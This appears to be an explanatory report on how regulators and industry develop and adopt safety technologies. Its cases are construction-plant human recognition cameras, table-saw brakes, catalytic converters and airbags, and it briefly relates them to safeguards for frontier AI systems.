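# Safety technologies for AI systems: how regulators and industry develop and adopt them

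## What safety technologies are and who brings them into use

A human form recognition system consists of cameras on a digger or other heavy machine and software that distinguishes people from objects and sounds a warning when someone comes too close. On an excavator, the system usually has two warning zones. A person who comes within five metres sets off a beep and an amber light in the cab. Within two metres, the light turns red, a voice alarm warns the driver, and a loudspeaker outside tells the pedestrian to move away. These are roughly the defaults in *Good Practice Guidance for Use of Machine-mounted Human Form Recognition Systems* (2025), a draft guide from the Construction Plant-hire Association (CPA), the British trade body for firms that rent out building machinery.

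The cameras exist because drivers cannot see much of the ground around their vehicles. *Application of a risk-based method to evaluate operator visibility*, by researchers at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety, reports that the body and boom of some excavators block up to about half of the driver's direct view. Moving vehicles killed an average of 22 workers a year in Great Britain over the five years to March 2026, or 17% of all deaths in work accidents, according to HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026).

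Suppliers already sell several of these systems. Before most building sites use one, somebody must find out whether the cameras work in rain, dust and low sun, and decide how often a system may miss a person and still be acceptable. Machine owners have to buy the system, and drivers have to tolerate it. At some point a client, a contractor or a government may require it. Companies and regulators divide these jobs differently from one industry to the next, which affects both how fast a device spreads and whether it is good enough to be widely used.

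### Safety tools and safeguards

A safety technology is a device, program or technical method whose main purpose is to prevent accidents or limit their harm, such as the guard on a circular saw or a train's automatic brake. Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy, a research group that has written a guide to choosing such technologies, sorts them into prevention, precaution, prediction and protection, according to *Safety tech framework targets industrial risk reduction* in the trade publication HSE Review. The group also reviewed more than 19,000 patents for fall protection, filed between 2004 and 2024, and found that inventors were moving from mechanical devices towards digital monitors and predictive tools. The definition is harder to apply to technologies that also serve other purposes. In its standard for digger cameras, for example, the contractor Skanska UK expects staff to use the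 cameras' data to improve productivity as well as safety.

Two kinds of safety technology involve AI. An AI-based safety tool makes some other dangerous activity safer by using machine learning, which is software that picks up patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The digger camera is an example. A safeguard makes an AI system itself safer. Examples include a filter that blocks requests for help with building a weapon and a monitor that flags suspicious behaviour by an AI system working on a task. Safeguards matter most for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

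Both technologies raise the same questions about adoption. Drivers learn to ignore a camera that keeps mistaking other objects for people, and CPA warns that they may be tempted to tamper with it. Users likewise lose patience with a filter that refuses harmless requests. Either technology can pass a test and then fail in conditions the test didn't cover, and somebody has to decide who checks it and whether to make it compulsory.

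They differ, though, in who gets hurt when they fail. A failed camera endangers the few people near one machine, most of whom work there and know the machine is dangerous, while a failed safeguard can harm people who have never used the AI system and live far from its maker.

Safeguards also change faster in frontier AI than in construction, though the two differ only in degree. Balfour Beatty, one of Britain's largest building contractors, was on version 2.0 of its camera requirements in July 2024 and on version 4.1 by June 2026, and its deadlines for further features run into March 2027. That is quick for a building site. CPA suggests that a system should stay usable and updatable for about five years after purchase. Developers of frontier AI replace their models within months and can change a safeguard for every user at once.

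The regulator, HSE, has half a century of inspections and accident reports to draw on, and it already treats AI in the workplace as part of its job. Frontier AI has no regulator with a comparable history.

### What each party holds

Companies have the operating data. Balfour Beatty's *Human Form Recognition Camera Specification* (2026) requires every system to log the time, place and zone of each detection. For detections rated high or medium risk, the system must also upload a video clip that starts five seconds before the person enters the zone and ends five seconds after. A contractor can use these records to find where on a site people repeatedly walk into danger, which cameras are misaligned, and how many alarms went off when no person was there. Inspectors do not routinely see this data. Manufacturers and suppliers have most of the engineering knowledge, because they know what images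 they trained the software on and where it tends to fail.

"Industry" includes several parties with different interests. Hire firms own many of the machines, and data protection law applies because the videos can identify individual workers. On legal advice, CPA suggested in its draft that hire firms consider avoiding, wherever possible, supplying machines with working cameras, although the draft's foreword urges the industry to adopt good practice on those same cameras. Clients also influence the decision. Skanska UK's decision chart for its projects includes whether the client requires the cameras, while Balfour Beatty notes that some clients, such as military sites and nuclear installations, may forbid recording.

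A regulator has legal power and a view of the whole industry. Employers must report work-related deaths, so HSE can see patterns that no single contractor would encounter often enough to notice. It can also do research that no supplier has much reason to pay for, such as the work on blind spots. But it mostly lacks data on near misses. If somebody steps in front of a digger and steps back again, the contractor may have a video of it on a server, but HSE will probably never know.

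Standards bodies turn scattered practice into technical standards, which are published specifications usually written by committees of companies, experts and officials. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has one for object detection on earth-moving machinery and another for collision warning. Balfour Beatty and Skanska UK say that no single standard covers everything such a camera needs. Test houses provide part of assurance, the testing, auditing and documentation that give others grounds to trust a system. Balfour Beatty developed its test with one such test house, the vehicle engineering firm MIRA.

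Insurers see claims from many firms and can price risk or refuse to cover it. Trade unions represent the people who work in front of the machines and are filmed by them. CPA's draft lists 23 working group members from contractors, hire firms, suppliers, trade bodies and similar organisations, including one from HSE but none from a union. The guidance may still be right, but a worker might have had views on how long an employer may keep the footage.

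Accident investigators work out why an accident happened and recommend changes. Many countries keep aviation and rail investigators separate from the regulator, partly so that they can criticise it. On British building sites, HSE both regulates and investigates. CPA wants a data logger in every camera system so that someone can reconstruct what the software did.

### From research to mandate

Safety technologies often come into use through a rough sequence of steps. Companies, universities and regulators first research together what causes accidents and what might prevent them. The next step is a pilot, a limited trial in real or near-real use. Once several products exist, a committee writes a technical standard so that buyers can compare them. Companies may then make a voluntary commitment, a public promise to adopt the technology by a certain date with no legal penalty for failing, as carmakers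 have done with automatic brakes. The last step is a mandate, a legal requirement to install or use the technology.

Digger cameras have followed this order only loosely. The manufacturer Caterpillar and the hire firm Flannery tested one system for two years on eight machines at sites of HS2, a high-speed railway, according to BIMplus' *Cat successfully tests smart detection system on Flannery's HS2 plant*. In 2023 HSE brought a maker of similar software into a regulatory sandbox, a time-limited arrangement in which companies work through a new product with the regulator. Then, before any industry-wide guidance existed, large contractors began to require the cameras. The Construction Index's *Balfour Beatty mandates human recognition cameras on mobile plant* reports that in July 2024 Balfour Beatty required them on excavators above 13 tonnes and on several other kinds of machine. This requirement,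 which the trade press calls a mandate, applies only to work for Balfour Beatty, so a subcontractor who dislikes it can look for work elsewhere.

The guidance came afterwards. CPA (2025) says that its members and contractors had raised problems with fitting the cameras and handling their data. A working group started in September 2024, and CPA consulted the public in spring 2025 and published the final guide at the end of July. Aaron Davis, who chaired the group, conceded in CPA's *New publication from the Plant Safety Group on Use of Machine-mounted HFRS* (2025) that few applicable standards existed and that some of the guide's specifications were still "an industry aspiration".

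A rough common standard was forming anyway, because contractors copied one another. Skanska UK says it drew heavily on other contractors' work and tried not to contradict it, to spare suppliers the cost of conflicting demands. Balfour Beatty supplied the diagrams of detection zones in CPA's draft. No British law mentions the cameras. In other industries, legislators have acted first by passing technology-forcing mandates, which nobody can meet with the technology available at the time.

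### Results, devices and duties

A requirement can specify either a result or a device. A performance standard specifies the result and leaves the means open. Under the one in an annex to CPA's draft, a system can use any combination of sensors and software, but it must detect at least 95% of human forms in each zone, with no complete failure in the inner zone and no more than three misses in a row in the outer one. Testers place a person in each square of a one-metre grid and repeat the test for six colours of clothing and eight postures or movements, including crouching, running and standing half hidden.

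A design standard states which device or construction to use. Skanska UK, for example, asks for colour cameras with 720p resolution and 25 frames a second. Anyone with a data sheet can check that quickly, but the requirement would exclude a better system that worked differently, and a camera can meet it and still fail to recognise a kneeling man. Most documents mix the two kinds of standard. Balfour Beatty, for example, demands both detection accuracy above 95% and 250 hours of video storage.

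Performance standards are difficult too, because someone must choose the pass mark and the test. A 95% pass mark allows one miss in twenty. CPA's annex gives no figure for false alarms, only "an acceptable level", and the main text of the same draft says the guide cannot define an accuracy level because standards vary and the technology is changing. The committee seems to have been understandably undecided about whether to set one.

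Laws can be divided in a similar way into prescriptive and goal-setting ones. A prescriptive law might require every excavator above a certain weight to carry a certain kind of camera. A goal-setting law imposes a safety duty and leaves the company to choose how to meet it and justify that choice. The standard example, Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, requires employers to protect their workers, and others whom the work affects, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 case about a death in a coal mine, British courts have taken that phrase to mean that an employer must reduce a risk unless the cost, time and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In a prosecution, the employer must prove that nothing more was reasonably practicable.

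HSE says the law applies to AI, as to any other technology a company uses, because it sets objectives without prescribing how to achieve them. The law also makes whoever creates a risk responsible for controlling it. This duty can become stricter without new legislation. When digger cameras were rare and unreliable, a contractor could fairly say that fitting them was not reasonably practicable, but that becomes harder to argue each year that large competitors routinely fit them. A contractor who could have fenced people off from the machine also cannot meet the duty with an alarm instead, and CPA and Skanska UK both say that the cameras are not enough on their own.

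The weakness of goal-setting law is that it is vague. A small firm with two diggers may not know how much it must do to comply, and an inspector has to argue the point site by site. Industry guidance supplies much of the missing detail, so the people who write it have a good deal of influence over what the law means in practice.

### The safety case

For the most hazardous activities, regulators often want the company to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose a contractor wrote one for running an excavator beside a path that its own workers use, although British law does not require it. The contractor would claim that the excavator can work there without unacceptable risk to people on foot. It might argue that a fence keeps nearly everyone out, that the camera warns the driver about anyone who gets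 past the fence, and that work stops if the camera fails. The evidence would be a site plan, the results of the 95% test and the log of daily checks.

A critic can now challenge a particular step. If the testers worked only in dry weather and the site is often foggy, the evidence does not support the argument about the camera, and the contractor must test again, stop work in fog or put up a better fence. Nuclear operators in Britain have to make such cases. In *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency used a mock case to explore how AI might fit into the nuclear industry.

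### What different kinds of evidence can show

A year or two of national death counts can't show whether cameras on diggers save lives. Even if the underlying risk stayed constant, the number of workers killed by moving vehicles would usually vary between about 13 and 31 a year by chance alone. To estimate the effect of a commitment or mandate, statistical studies need large numbers, many years of data or a more common kind of accident, along with a comparison group that resembles the users in other respects.

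Pilots are too small to show much about deaths. Eight machines over two years can show whether the cameras survive the mud and whether drivers switch them off. Contractors can instead count people entering the danger zones, which happens far more often than deaths, but the count depends on the cameras' settings. CPA's draft recommends 250 degrees of detection around an excavator and Balfour Beatty now specifies 270, so a site that changed from 250 to 270 could record more intrusions even if nobody behaved differently. A trial that randomly assigns cameras to some machines or sites deals with many of these problems, at least for the conditions of the trial.

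Theory can explain why a firm might not adopt a useful device, but not how often this happens. Case histories give the order of events and the reasons people offered at the time, though they don't show what would have happened under another policy. Standards and approval documents are good evidence of what a company must prove, but they reveal little about what happens on site. Surveys can measure how many firms have bought the cameras and whether drivers say they trust them, but not whether that trust is justified.

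## Theory: why useful safety technology spreads slowly

A safety device costs money every year, and in most years the accident it guards against would not have happened anyway. A firm that cares only about money should buy one if

(cut in yearly accident probability) × (cost of an accident) × (share of that cost the firm bears) > yearly price of the device.

Suppose a device costs £100,000 a year and cuts the yearly risk of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. An accident would cost £20 million in all, of which the firm would bear 30%. The device would save the firm 1% × £20 million × 30%, or £60,000 a year, which is less than its price, so the firm doesn't buy it. Society would have saved £200,000 a year, which is twice the price.

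The rule leaves out a good deal. Managers may care about their workers for the workers' own sake, which has the same effect as a larger share, and most people are bad at judging risks of 1% or 2%. But the rule explains how a sensible firm can turn down a device that is well worth having.

The share is below 100% partly because injured people bear pain and lost earnings themselves, and the state pays for much of their treatment. HSE estimates that work accidents and illness cost Britain £22.9 billion in 2023/24, including the value of lost quality of life. Injuries accounted for about £6.5 billion of this. Simons (2025) reports that individuals, employers and taxpayers all bore part of the total.

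A firm may also be unable to pay for all the harm it causes. If it owns £6 million and causes £20 million of harm, it can pay for at most 30% of it. *The judgment proof problem* (Shavell, 1986) found that insurance does not necessarily fix this. Someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of liability cover spends seven-tenths of the premium on debts they could never have paid, so they may rationally go without. Governments can make insurance compulsory. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) concluded that this tends to improve incentives to take care when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and can weaken them otherwise. For example, an insurer can easily check that a digger has a camera, but not that the driver leaves it switched on.

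### Liability, subsidies and mandates

Governments can change the firm's decision in several ways. In the example, the firm breaks even when it bears 50% of the accident cost, so a liability law that raised its share above 50% would make the device worth buying. A subsidy of just over £40,000 a year would also make it worth buying, but the government would be paying some firms that would have bought the device anyway.

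A mandate works only if breaking it costs more than obeying it. The device leaves the firm £40,000 a year worse off, so if inspectors catch one offender in ten each year, the fine must exceed £400,000. A mandate also applies to firms where the device costs society more than it saves. On a site where it cuts the risk from 0.2% to 0.1%, society would save £20,000 a year and spend £100,000.

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, argued that the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators often know too little about the risk and firms often escape paying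 in full. If this is right, safety devices should spread without a mandate where firms are rich enough to pay for the harm and victims can easily show who hurt them, and more slowly where the harm appears years later or is spread across many people who each suffer a little.

### The T.J. Hooper

Liability gives a firm little incentive to adopt a safety device if the firm can defend itself by pointing out that its competitors don't use the device either. An American case about two tugs largely removed that defence.

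In March 1928 the tugs T.J. Hooper and Montrose left Virginia for New York and New England, each towing three barges of coal. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale caught them near Atlantic City the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank. Four other tugs had put in at the breakwater. Three of their captains testified that they had received weather reports by radio. The Hooper and the Montrose had radios too, but these were the captains' own and barely worked, and one was home-made. The tugs' owner argued that it had no duty, under statute or otherwise, to provide a radio.

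The trial judge, Coxe (1931), in *The T.J. Hooper*, found against the owner on fairly conventional grounds. One captain had testified that 90% of tugs on the coast carried good radios, and Coxe concluded that the practice was almost universal. On appeal, Learned Hand also found against the owner, but he saw no real custom, because only one company supplied its tugs with radios and the rest relied on their crews. Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, wrote that an entire trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must decide for themselves what prudence requires.

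Hand expressed the test as an inequality in a 1947 judgment about another sunken barge. An owner is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the harm. This is the same as the adoption rule when the firm's share of the harm is 100%.

A ruling of this kind can lead even a firm that could never pay for the whole accident to buy the device. Under strict liability, the firm with £6 million pays for any accident it causes, careful or not, so the device saves it only £60,000 a year. Under a negligence rule, a firm that has taken reasonable care owes nothing. If courts regard the device as part of reasonable care, fitting it removes the firm's entire expected loss of 2% × £6 million, or £120,000 a year, and the firm buys it. This calculation optimistically assumes that victims always sue and that courts judge correctly.

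The facts in Hooper were also unusually favourable to the victims. A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and the captain of the Montrose admitted that he would certainly have taken shelter if he had heard the forecast. With a newer device, a victim may struggle to prove that it would have prevented the accident. American courts were still citing the case in 2023, but they treat custom as evidence of what is reasonable. In 1996 a federal appeals court warned against finding that a whole trade had lagged without good reason. If liability drives adoption, it should do so mainly for cheap, proven devices, and firms should hurry to buy them once a few competitors have.

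### What a pilot is worth

The example so far assumes that the device works. Suppose instead that it has a 40% chance of working as described and a 60% chance of doing nothing. The expected saving to society falls to 40% of £200,000, or £80,000 a year, which is less than the price. Even a buyer who counted all the harm would now decline, and a mandate would waste an average of £20,000 a year per firm covered.

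Suppose a pilot could show for certain whether the device works. If it works, the public-spirited buyer installs it and gains £100,000 a year (£200,000 minus £100,000). If it doesn't, the buyer spends nothing more. Since the chance that the device works is 40%, the pilot is worth 40% of £100,000, or £40,000, for each year the device would be in use. A pilot that gives the right answer only 80% of the time, whether or not the device works, is worth £20,000 a year.

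The pilot is worth nothing to the original firm, which bears 30% of the harm, because even a device proven to work would save it £60,000 and cost £100,000. Pilots help when doubt is what stops firms from buying. If a pilot succeeds and nobody acts on it, that suggests a different obstacle, probably the share of the harm that firms bear or the price of the device.

Even firms that would act on the result may not pay for the pilot. Suppose the pilot costs £1 million and the device lasts five years. One public-spirited firm would gain £200,000 from the result, while six would together gain £1.2 million. Each would prefer the others to pay, since the result will probably become known. This is an argument for joint research or public money. If this argument is correct, most pilots of devices that any supplier can copy should have several sponsors or government funding, while a supplier with a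 patent has more reason to pay alone.

### Reasons to hold back

Some devices work only if other firms install compatible ones. Train control on track shared by several railways is an example. Suppose a device would save its buyer £200,000 a year if every other firm had it, and proportionately less if fewer did. If it costs £100,000 a year, it is worth buying only once more than half of the others have it. No firm wants to buy first, although all would be better off if they bought together. Adoption should then stay near zero for years and rise steeply once the firms agree on a standard and a date, whereas a device that works alone should spread gradually.

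Firms also wait when they expect a rule but don't know what it will require. A firm that would gain £20,000 from buying a year early may hold off if it sees a 25% chance that the final rule will force it to replace the device at a cost of £100,000. The historian Ann Johnson (2016) writes in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* that companies facing pollution rules in the 1970s demanded that the government settle those rules, since uncertainty could be a greater threat than the rules themselves. If so, purchases should slow while a rule is pending and pick up once the government adopts or drops it.

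Firms may also worry that a safety device's recordings will be used against them in court. A digger camera that saves a clip of every near miss, for example, may give a victim's lawyer proof that the contractor knew about the danger. In the worked example, the firm without the device expects to pay 2% × £20 million × 30%, or £120,000 a year. If the recordings raised the share of the harm it pays for to 60%, it would still expect to pay £120,000 a year, even though the device had halved the accidents. Recordings can also clear a firm of blame, so the effect could go either way. But if fear of the courts matters much, we would expect firms to accept alarms more readily than data loggers, and to record more where the law limits the use of the data in lawsuits.

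### Patents and the table saw

A table saw has a motor-driven blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes the wood into it. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that regulates the safety of household goods, estimates in *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) that US emergency departments treated 26,500 injuries from these blades in 2017, including about 2,800 amputations.

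SawStop sells saws with a brake that can reduce a blade injury to a minor cut. ENR's *Safety Commission Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Rule* explains that the saw sends a small electrical charge through the blade. Skin conducts electricity better than dry wood, so the saw can detect a finger and stop the blade. The brake damages the blade, and the owner must also buy a new cartridge for $100 to $150. Wet wood can set off the brake by mistake.

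SawStop's founder Stephen Gass and several associates asked CPSC in April 2003 to require protection of this kind on table saws. CPSC voted to grant the petition in July 2006, according to its *Revised Final Table Saws Market Research Report*. It began the rulemaking in 2011, proposed a rule in 2017 and issued a revised proposal in November 2023. The proposal set a performance standard under which the saw may cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into a probe that stands in for a finger and approaches the blade at one metre a second. That gives the saw about 3.5 milliseconds to react after contact.

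CPSC estimated that the rule would prevent or lessen about 49,000 injuries a year, with net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion. The industry's voluntary standard had required better blade guards on new saws since 2010, and CPSC found no fall in injuries. However, a CPSC study of injuries in 2017 suggested that saws with the new guards might be safer.

Hobbyists risk their own fingers, so a low share of the harm cannot explain why so few of them buy the brake. They may underrate the danger, and the price puts them off. ENR found that SawStop's cheapest saw cost about $899, compared with $129 to $599 for ordinary saws of the same type. Large contractors already widely require the safer saws.

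Patents have kept at least one competitor out of the market. Bosch made a saw that pulled the blade out of the way without damaging it. SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission, which found that Bosch had infringed two patents and banned imports of its saws in January 2017. The companies later reached an agreement, but Bosch never resumed sales. Another firm, Felder, sells an expensive saw that senses an approaching hand and drops the blade below the table before contact. CPSC staff had identified Felder's system as a potential competitor, and in May 2024 SawStop sued Felder as well.

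Patents can take away the freedom that a performance standard is supposed to give manufacturers. The Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* argues that some of the patents appear to cover any device that reacts to contact fast enough, however it works. The institute represents SawStop's competitors, who had an interest in reading the patents broadly, but the Bosch order also gave them reason to worry.

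SawStop tried to meet the objection by offering to give one important patent to the public on the day a rule took effect, Industry Today reports in *SawStop To Dedicate Key Patent for Table Saw Safety*. ENR says that patent expires in 2033. Feldman and Dziak (2024) replied in *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* that the company owned more than 100 patents and that its suit against Felder relied on three patents other than the one it had offered. Feldman had already voted against the 2023 proposal and complained in *Statement of Commissioner Peter A. Feldman* (2023) that CPSC did not know the status of most of the patents. The toolmaker Stanley Black & Decker wanted any rule to come with a commitment to license the patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, according to ToolGuyd's *Companies allege SawStop refused to license safety tech*.

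CPSC withdrew the proposal on 29 September 2025 and said in its Federal Register notice (2025) that any future attempt would have to start with a new proposal. In January 2026, CPSC (2026) listed the withdrawal among its achievements, saying that the rule would have mandated "a single patented" technology and created a monopoly. The proposal did not name a technology, though the patents might have given it much the same effect.

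A patent gives an inventor a reason to develop a brake that established manufacturers have not offered. But once the law requires the brake, customers can no longer refuse to pay for it, so the patent holder can charge far more. The government could insist on licences at a reasonable price, buy the patents or wait for them to expire. A bill in the House of Representatives would have delayed the rule until five years after SawStop's patents expired or became open to other manufacturers. CPSC estimated that each year of delay would eventually have meant about 49,000 injuries that the rule could have prevented or made less serious.

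If patents are the main obstacle, safer saws should get cheaper and sell better as the patents run out, even without a rule. If most hobbyists still buy ordinary saws well after 2033, when the brake could be much cheaper, the more likely explanation is that they don't think they need it.

### Forcing technology

With the table saw, CPSC could at least point to a working product. No existing device could meet the limits that the US Clean Air Act of 1970 set for car exhaust. Johnson notes that the law left companies free to choose how to comply. In *Union Electric Company v. EPA* (1976), the Supreme Court accepted that a state could set limits for a polluting plant even when no feasible technology could meet them.

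One argument for such a technology-forcing mandate is that companies' engineers know best what a new device would cost, but the companies gain from exaggerating. They will tell a regulator that a target is unachievable whether or not it is. Access Magazine, for example, reports that carmakers' early estimates of the cost of airbags averaged about 2.5 times those of regulators and insurers. Differing assumptions about production volumes and how to allocate costs produced much of the spread in estimates, so the gap does not prove that the carmakers were exaggerating.

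A deadline gives companies a reason to find out what they can do, but only if they believe the penalty will be enforced. Suppose a manufacturer must spend £100 million to develop a device in time. If it misses the deadline, officials can close its factories, which would cost it £1 billion, but it thinks there is only a 5% chance that they would. Its expected loss from doing nothing is £50 million, so it does nothing and claims the deadline is impossible to meet. A much smaller fine of £150 million would work better if officials were certain to collect it.

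The threat of penalties is weakest when every firm misses the deadline, because punishing all of them would shut down the industry. Once one firm complies, officials can penalise the rest, who can no longer easily claim that compliance is impossible. Regulators are therefore likely to postpone a deadline when no supplier has a working product and enforce it when at least one does. If firms were exaggerating the difficulty, costs should turn out well below their forecasts. But if the regulator overestimated what engineers can achieve, firms will spend heavily and still miss the deadline, or meet it with devices that work badly.

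### Responsive regulation and capture

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a way to make regulators' threats more believable in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They arranged a regulator's powers in a pyramid. Advice and persuasion form the base, and the regulator tries them first and uses them most. Warnings come next, then fines and prosecution, and finally the loss of the firm's licence. The regulator moves up when a firm refuses to cooperate and back down when it complies. Firms find a threat of small steps easier to believe than a threat of a single drastic one, and most should cooperate early because they can see what refusal leads to.

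On this theory, a voluntary commitment such as the carmakers' promise on automatic braking should work best when companies expect a mandate if they don't keep it. Companies should also respond better to a regulator with a range of penalties than to one that can only advise them or shut them down. If companies keep such promises equally well when they expect no mandate, something else, perhaps pressure from customers or insurers, is making them comply.

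A regulator that works closely with companies may come to serve them, which economists call regulatory capture. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few companies stand to gain or lose a great deal from a rule, so they hire lawyers and attend the meetings. The public has more at stake in total, but each person has so little at stake that hardly anyone takes part.

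Capture can produce strict rules as well as lax ones, since a company that already meets a tough standard may want the government to impose it on competitors. This makes the theory too easy to confirm. If CPSC had adopted the table-saw rule, critics could have said that SawStop had captured it, and now that CPSC has dropped the rule, they can say that the other manufacturers did. A fairer test is to identify beforehand who would gain from each version of a rule, and then see whether officials choose the version that was lobbied for even when the safety evidence supports another. One sign of capture would be a pass mark set exactly at the level the leading firms' products already meet.

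Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy was to give a third party, such as a trade union or a campaign group, the same information as the regulator and a place in the negotiations. CPA's working group on digger cameras had no union member or other such third party. If the remedy works, committees that include one should set stricter pass marks, or at least publish more of the data behind them.

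## Case histories of technology required by law before it was ready

Case histories sometimes reveal motives that nobody admitted at the time, because private letters and tapes become public decades later. But historians prefer to study laws that conspicuously succeeded or failed, so a few famous cases are weak evidence of how often technology-forcing mandates work.

No single case shows what companies would have done without the law, so it helps to compare two similar ones. In 1970, American carmakers faced technology-forcing mandates for crash protection and exhaust fumes. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, call the pair close to an ideal natural experiment because the same companies faced both mandates under the same government. Carmakers fitted catalytic converters to most new cars by 1975 but did not make airbags standard in large numbers until the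 late 1980s.

### Catalytic converters

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required 1975 model-year cars to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel than 1970 cars. It required a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. Congress wrote the percentages into the law and left a new agency, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), to enforce them.

A catalytic converter is a canister in the exhaust pipe containing a ceramic or metal surface coated with platinum or similar metals. On this surface, carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. Carmakers knew engines and at first wanted to modify them to meet the emission limits. Outside suppliers, such as the chemical firm Engelhard and the glassmaker Corning, had most of the knowledge of catalysts and stood to gain a large new market. Lead ruins the catalyst, so from 1974 EPA also required unleaded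 petrol for cars with converters, according to *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act*.

Some engineers welcomed the law. According to Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, argued in 1970 that individual buyers would not pay extra for a cleaner car, so the government had to create the market. The car companies mostly fought the law. *Clean Air Act of 1970*, from the advocacy site Cry Wolf Project, reproduces testimony in which a General Motors (GM) vice president warned Congress that fitting converters to every 1975 model could conceivably cause "complete stoppage of the entire production".

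The law allowed EPA's head to suspend the limits for one year if carmakers could not meet them, so the agency had to judge whether they could. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how EPA did its own technical assessments and held hearings between 1972 and 1975. Five manufacturers applied for the suspension. EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused it in May 1972, and the companies sued.

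In February 1973 a federal appeals court sent back EPA's decision not to delay the limits by a year. EPA had relied on predictions from adjusted test results to conclude that cars would still meet the limits after 50,000 miles, and the court found its reasoning inadequate. The judges also thought that wrongly refusing a delay would do more harm than wrongly granting one, because factories might close if EPA refused and the companies turned out to be right, while a year's delay would mean somewhat dirtier air.

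Honda had meanwhile shown EPA a small car that met the 1975 limits without a converter. This made it harder to call the limits impossible, although Detroit's carmakers replied that their cars were much heavier. In EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973), issued on 11 April, Ruckelshaus granted the extra year but set interim limits for 1975, which were stricter in California than elsewhere. The national limits were roughly four times as high as those in the law, yet carmakers still chose converters for most of their 1975 cars, and GM's production did not stop.

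After further postponements, the law's 90% cut in unburnt fuel took effect in 1980, five years late, and its carbon monoxide limit in 1981, six years late. Congress also loosened the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. Converters that dealt with all three pollutants reached American cars in large numbers only around 1980, so the companies seem to have been right that they could not meet the original nitrogen oxide deadline, but they were wrong to predict disaster from the simpler converter. Cars on American roads are now 99% cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026).

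### Airbags

In 1969, when only 25% to 30% of American motorists wore seat belts, the Transportation Secretary, John Volpe, gave notice of a rule requiring cars to protect occupants without any action on their part. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the new road safety regulator, issued the final rule in 1970. It was a performance standard, which required that a dummy 5 feet 9 inches tall come through a frontal crash into a barrier at up to 30 miles an hour without specified injuries. Volpe made clear that he expected carmakers to meet it with airbags. The deadline was July 1973 for front seats and July 1974 for the rest.

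Carmakers challenged the safety rules in court and lobbied the White House against them. In April 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of Ford complained about the rules to President Nixon, whose taping system recorded the meeting. That October NHTSA accepted a cheaper alternative to airbags, the ignition interlock, which stopped a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. In December 1972 a federal appeals court ruled that NHTSA could demand technology that did not yet exist. But it also found that the agency had not specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough for different laboratories to get the same result. The court ruled that airbags could not become compulsory until the agency had done so.

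Drivers hated the seat belt interlock, and in October 1974 Congress banned NHTSA from requiring it. By then GM had tested airbags in 1,000 Chevrolets, ordered 100,000 sets of sensors and begun to sell airbags as an option. It sold only 10,000 in three model years. Lee and colleagues consider that remarkably low, since a buyer who chose airbags also avoided the interlock. GM gave up and joined the other carmakers in opposing the rule.

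The requirement then changed with each administration. President Ford's Transportation Secretary set it aside in 1976 in favour of a demonstration programme. President Carter's restored it in 1977, with several years' notice, and President Reagan's officials dropped it in 1981. Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that NHTSA had not given adequate reasons for dropping it, partly because the agency had never considered simply requiring airbags. A new rule in 1984 called for automatic protection in all cars by the 1990 model year, but carmakers could satisfy it with belts that fastened themselves. Congress did not pass a law that effectively required airbags until 1991.

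By then carmakers had started to fit airbags anyway. Chrysler made driver airbags standard in its American-built cars in 1988, and Ford began to follow in 1989. In *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (2004), Abeles, Burke and colleagues found that costs fell sharply as production grew and that the mandate had little effect on sales. Carmakers had sometimes deliberately overestimated the costs early on, while the government and campaigners had often underestimated them.

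The companies' safety worries had some basis. Airbags strong enough to protect an unbelted adult man at 30 miles an hour could kill a child sitting close to the dashboard. NHTSA attributes more than 290 deaths in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008 to airbags, mostly older designs. Airbags have saved tens of thousands of people, so these deaths were a reason for gentler airbags and a better test, but hardly for a twenty-year delay. Still, a rule enforced in 1973 would probably have put the more dangerous design into every car.

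### Did politics make the difference?

Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, argue that politics and the regulatory process, rather than cost or complexity, explain why catalytic converters arrived so much sooner than airbags. In an earlier paper, which Lee and colleagues summarise, Gerard and Lave stressed that NHTSA could postpone its own deadline, while EPA depended on Congress for delays. Carmakers therefore had more to gain from lobbying NHTSA.

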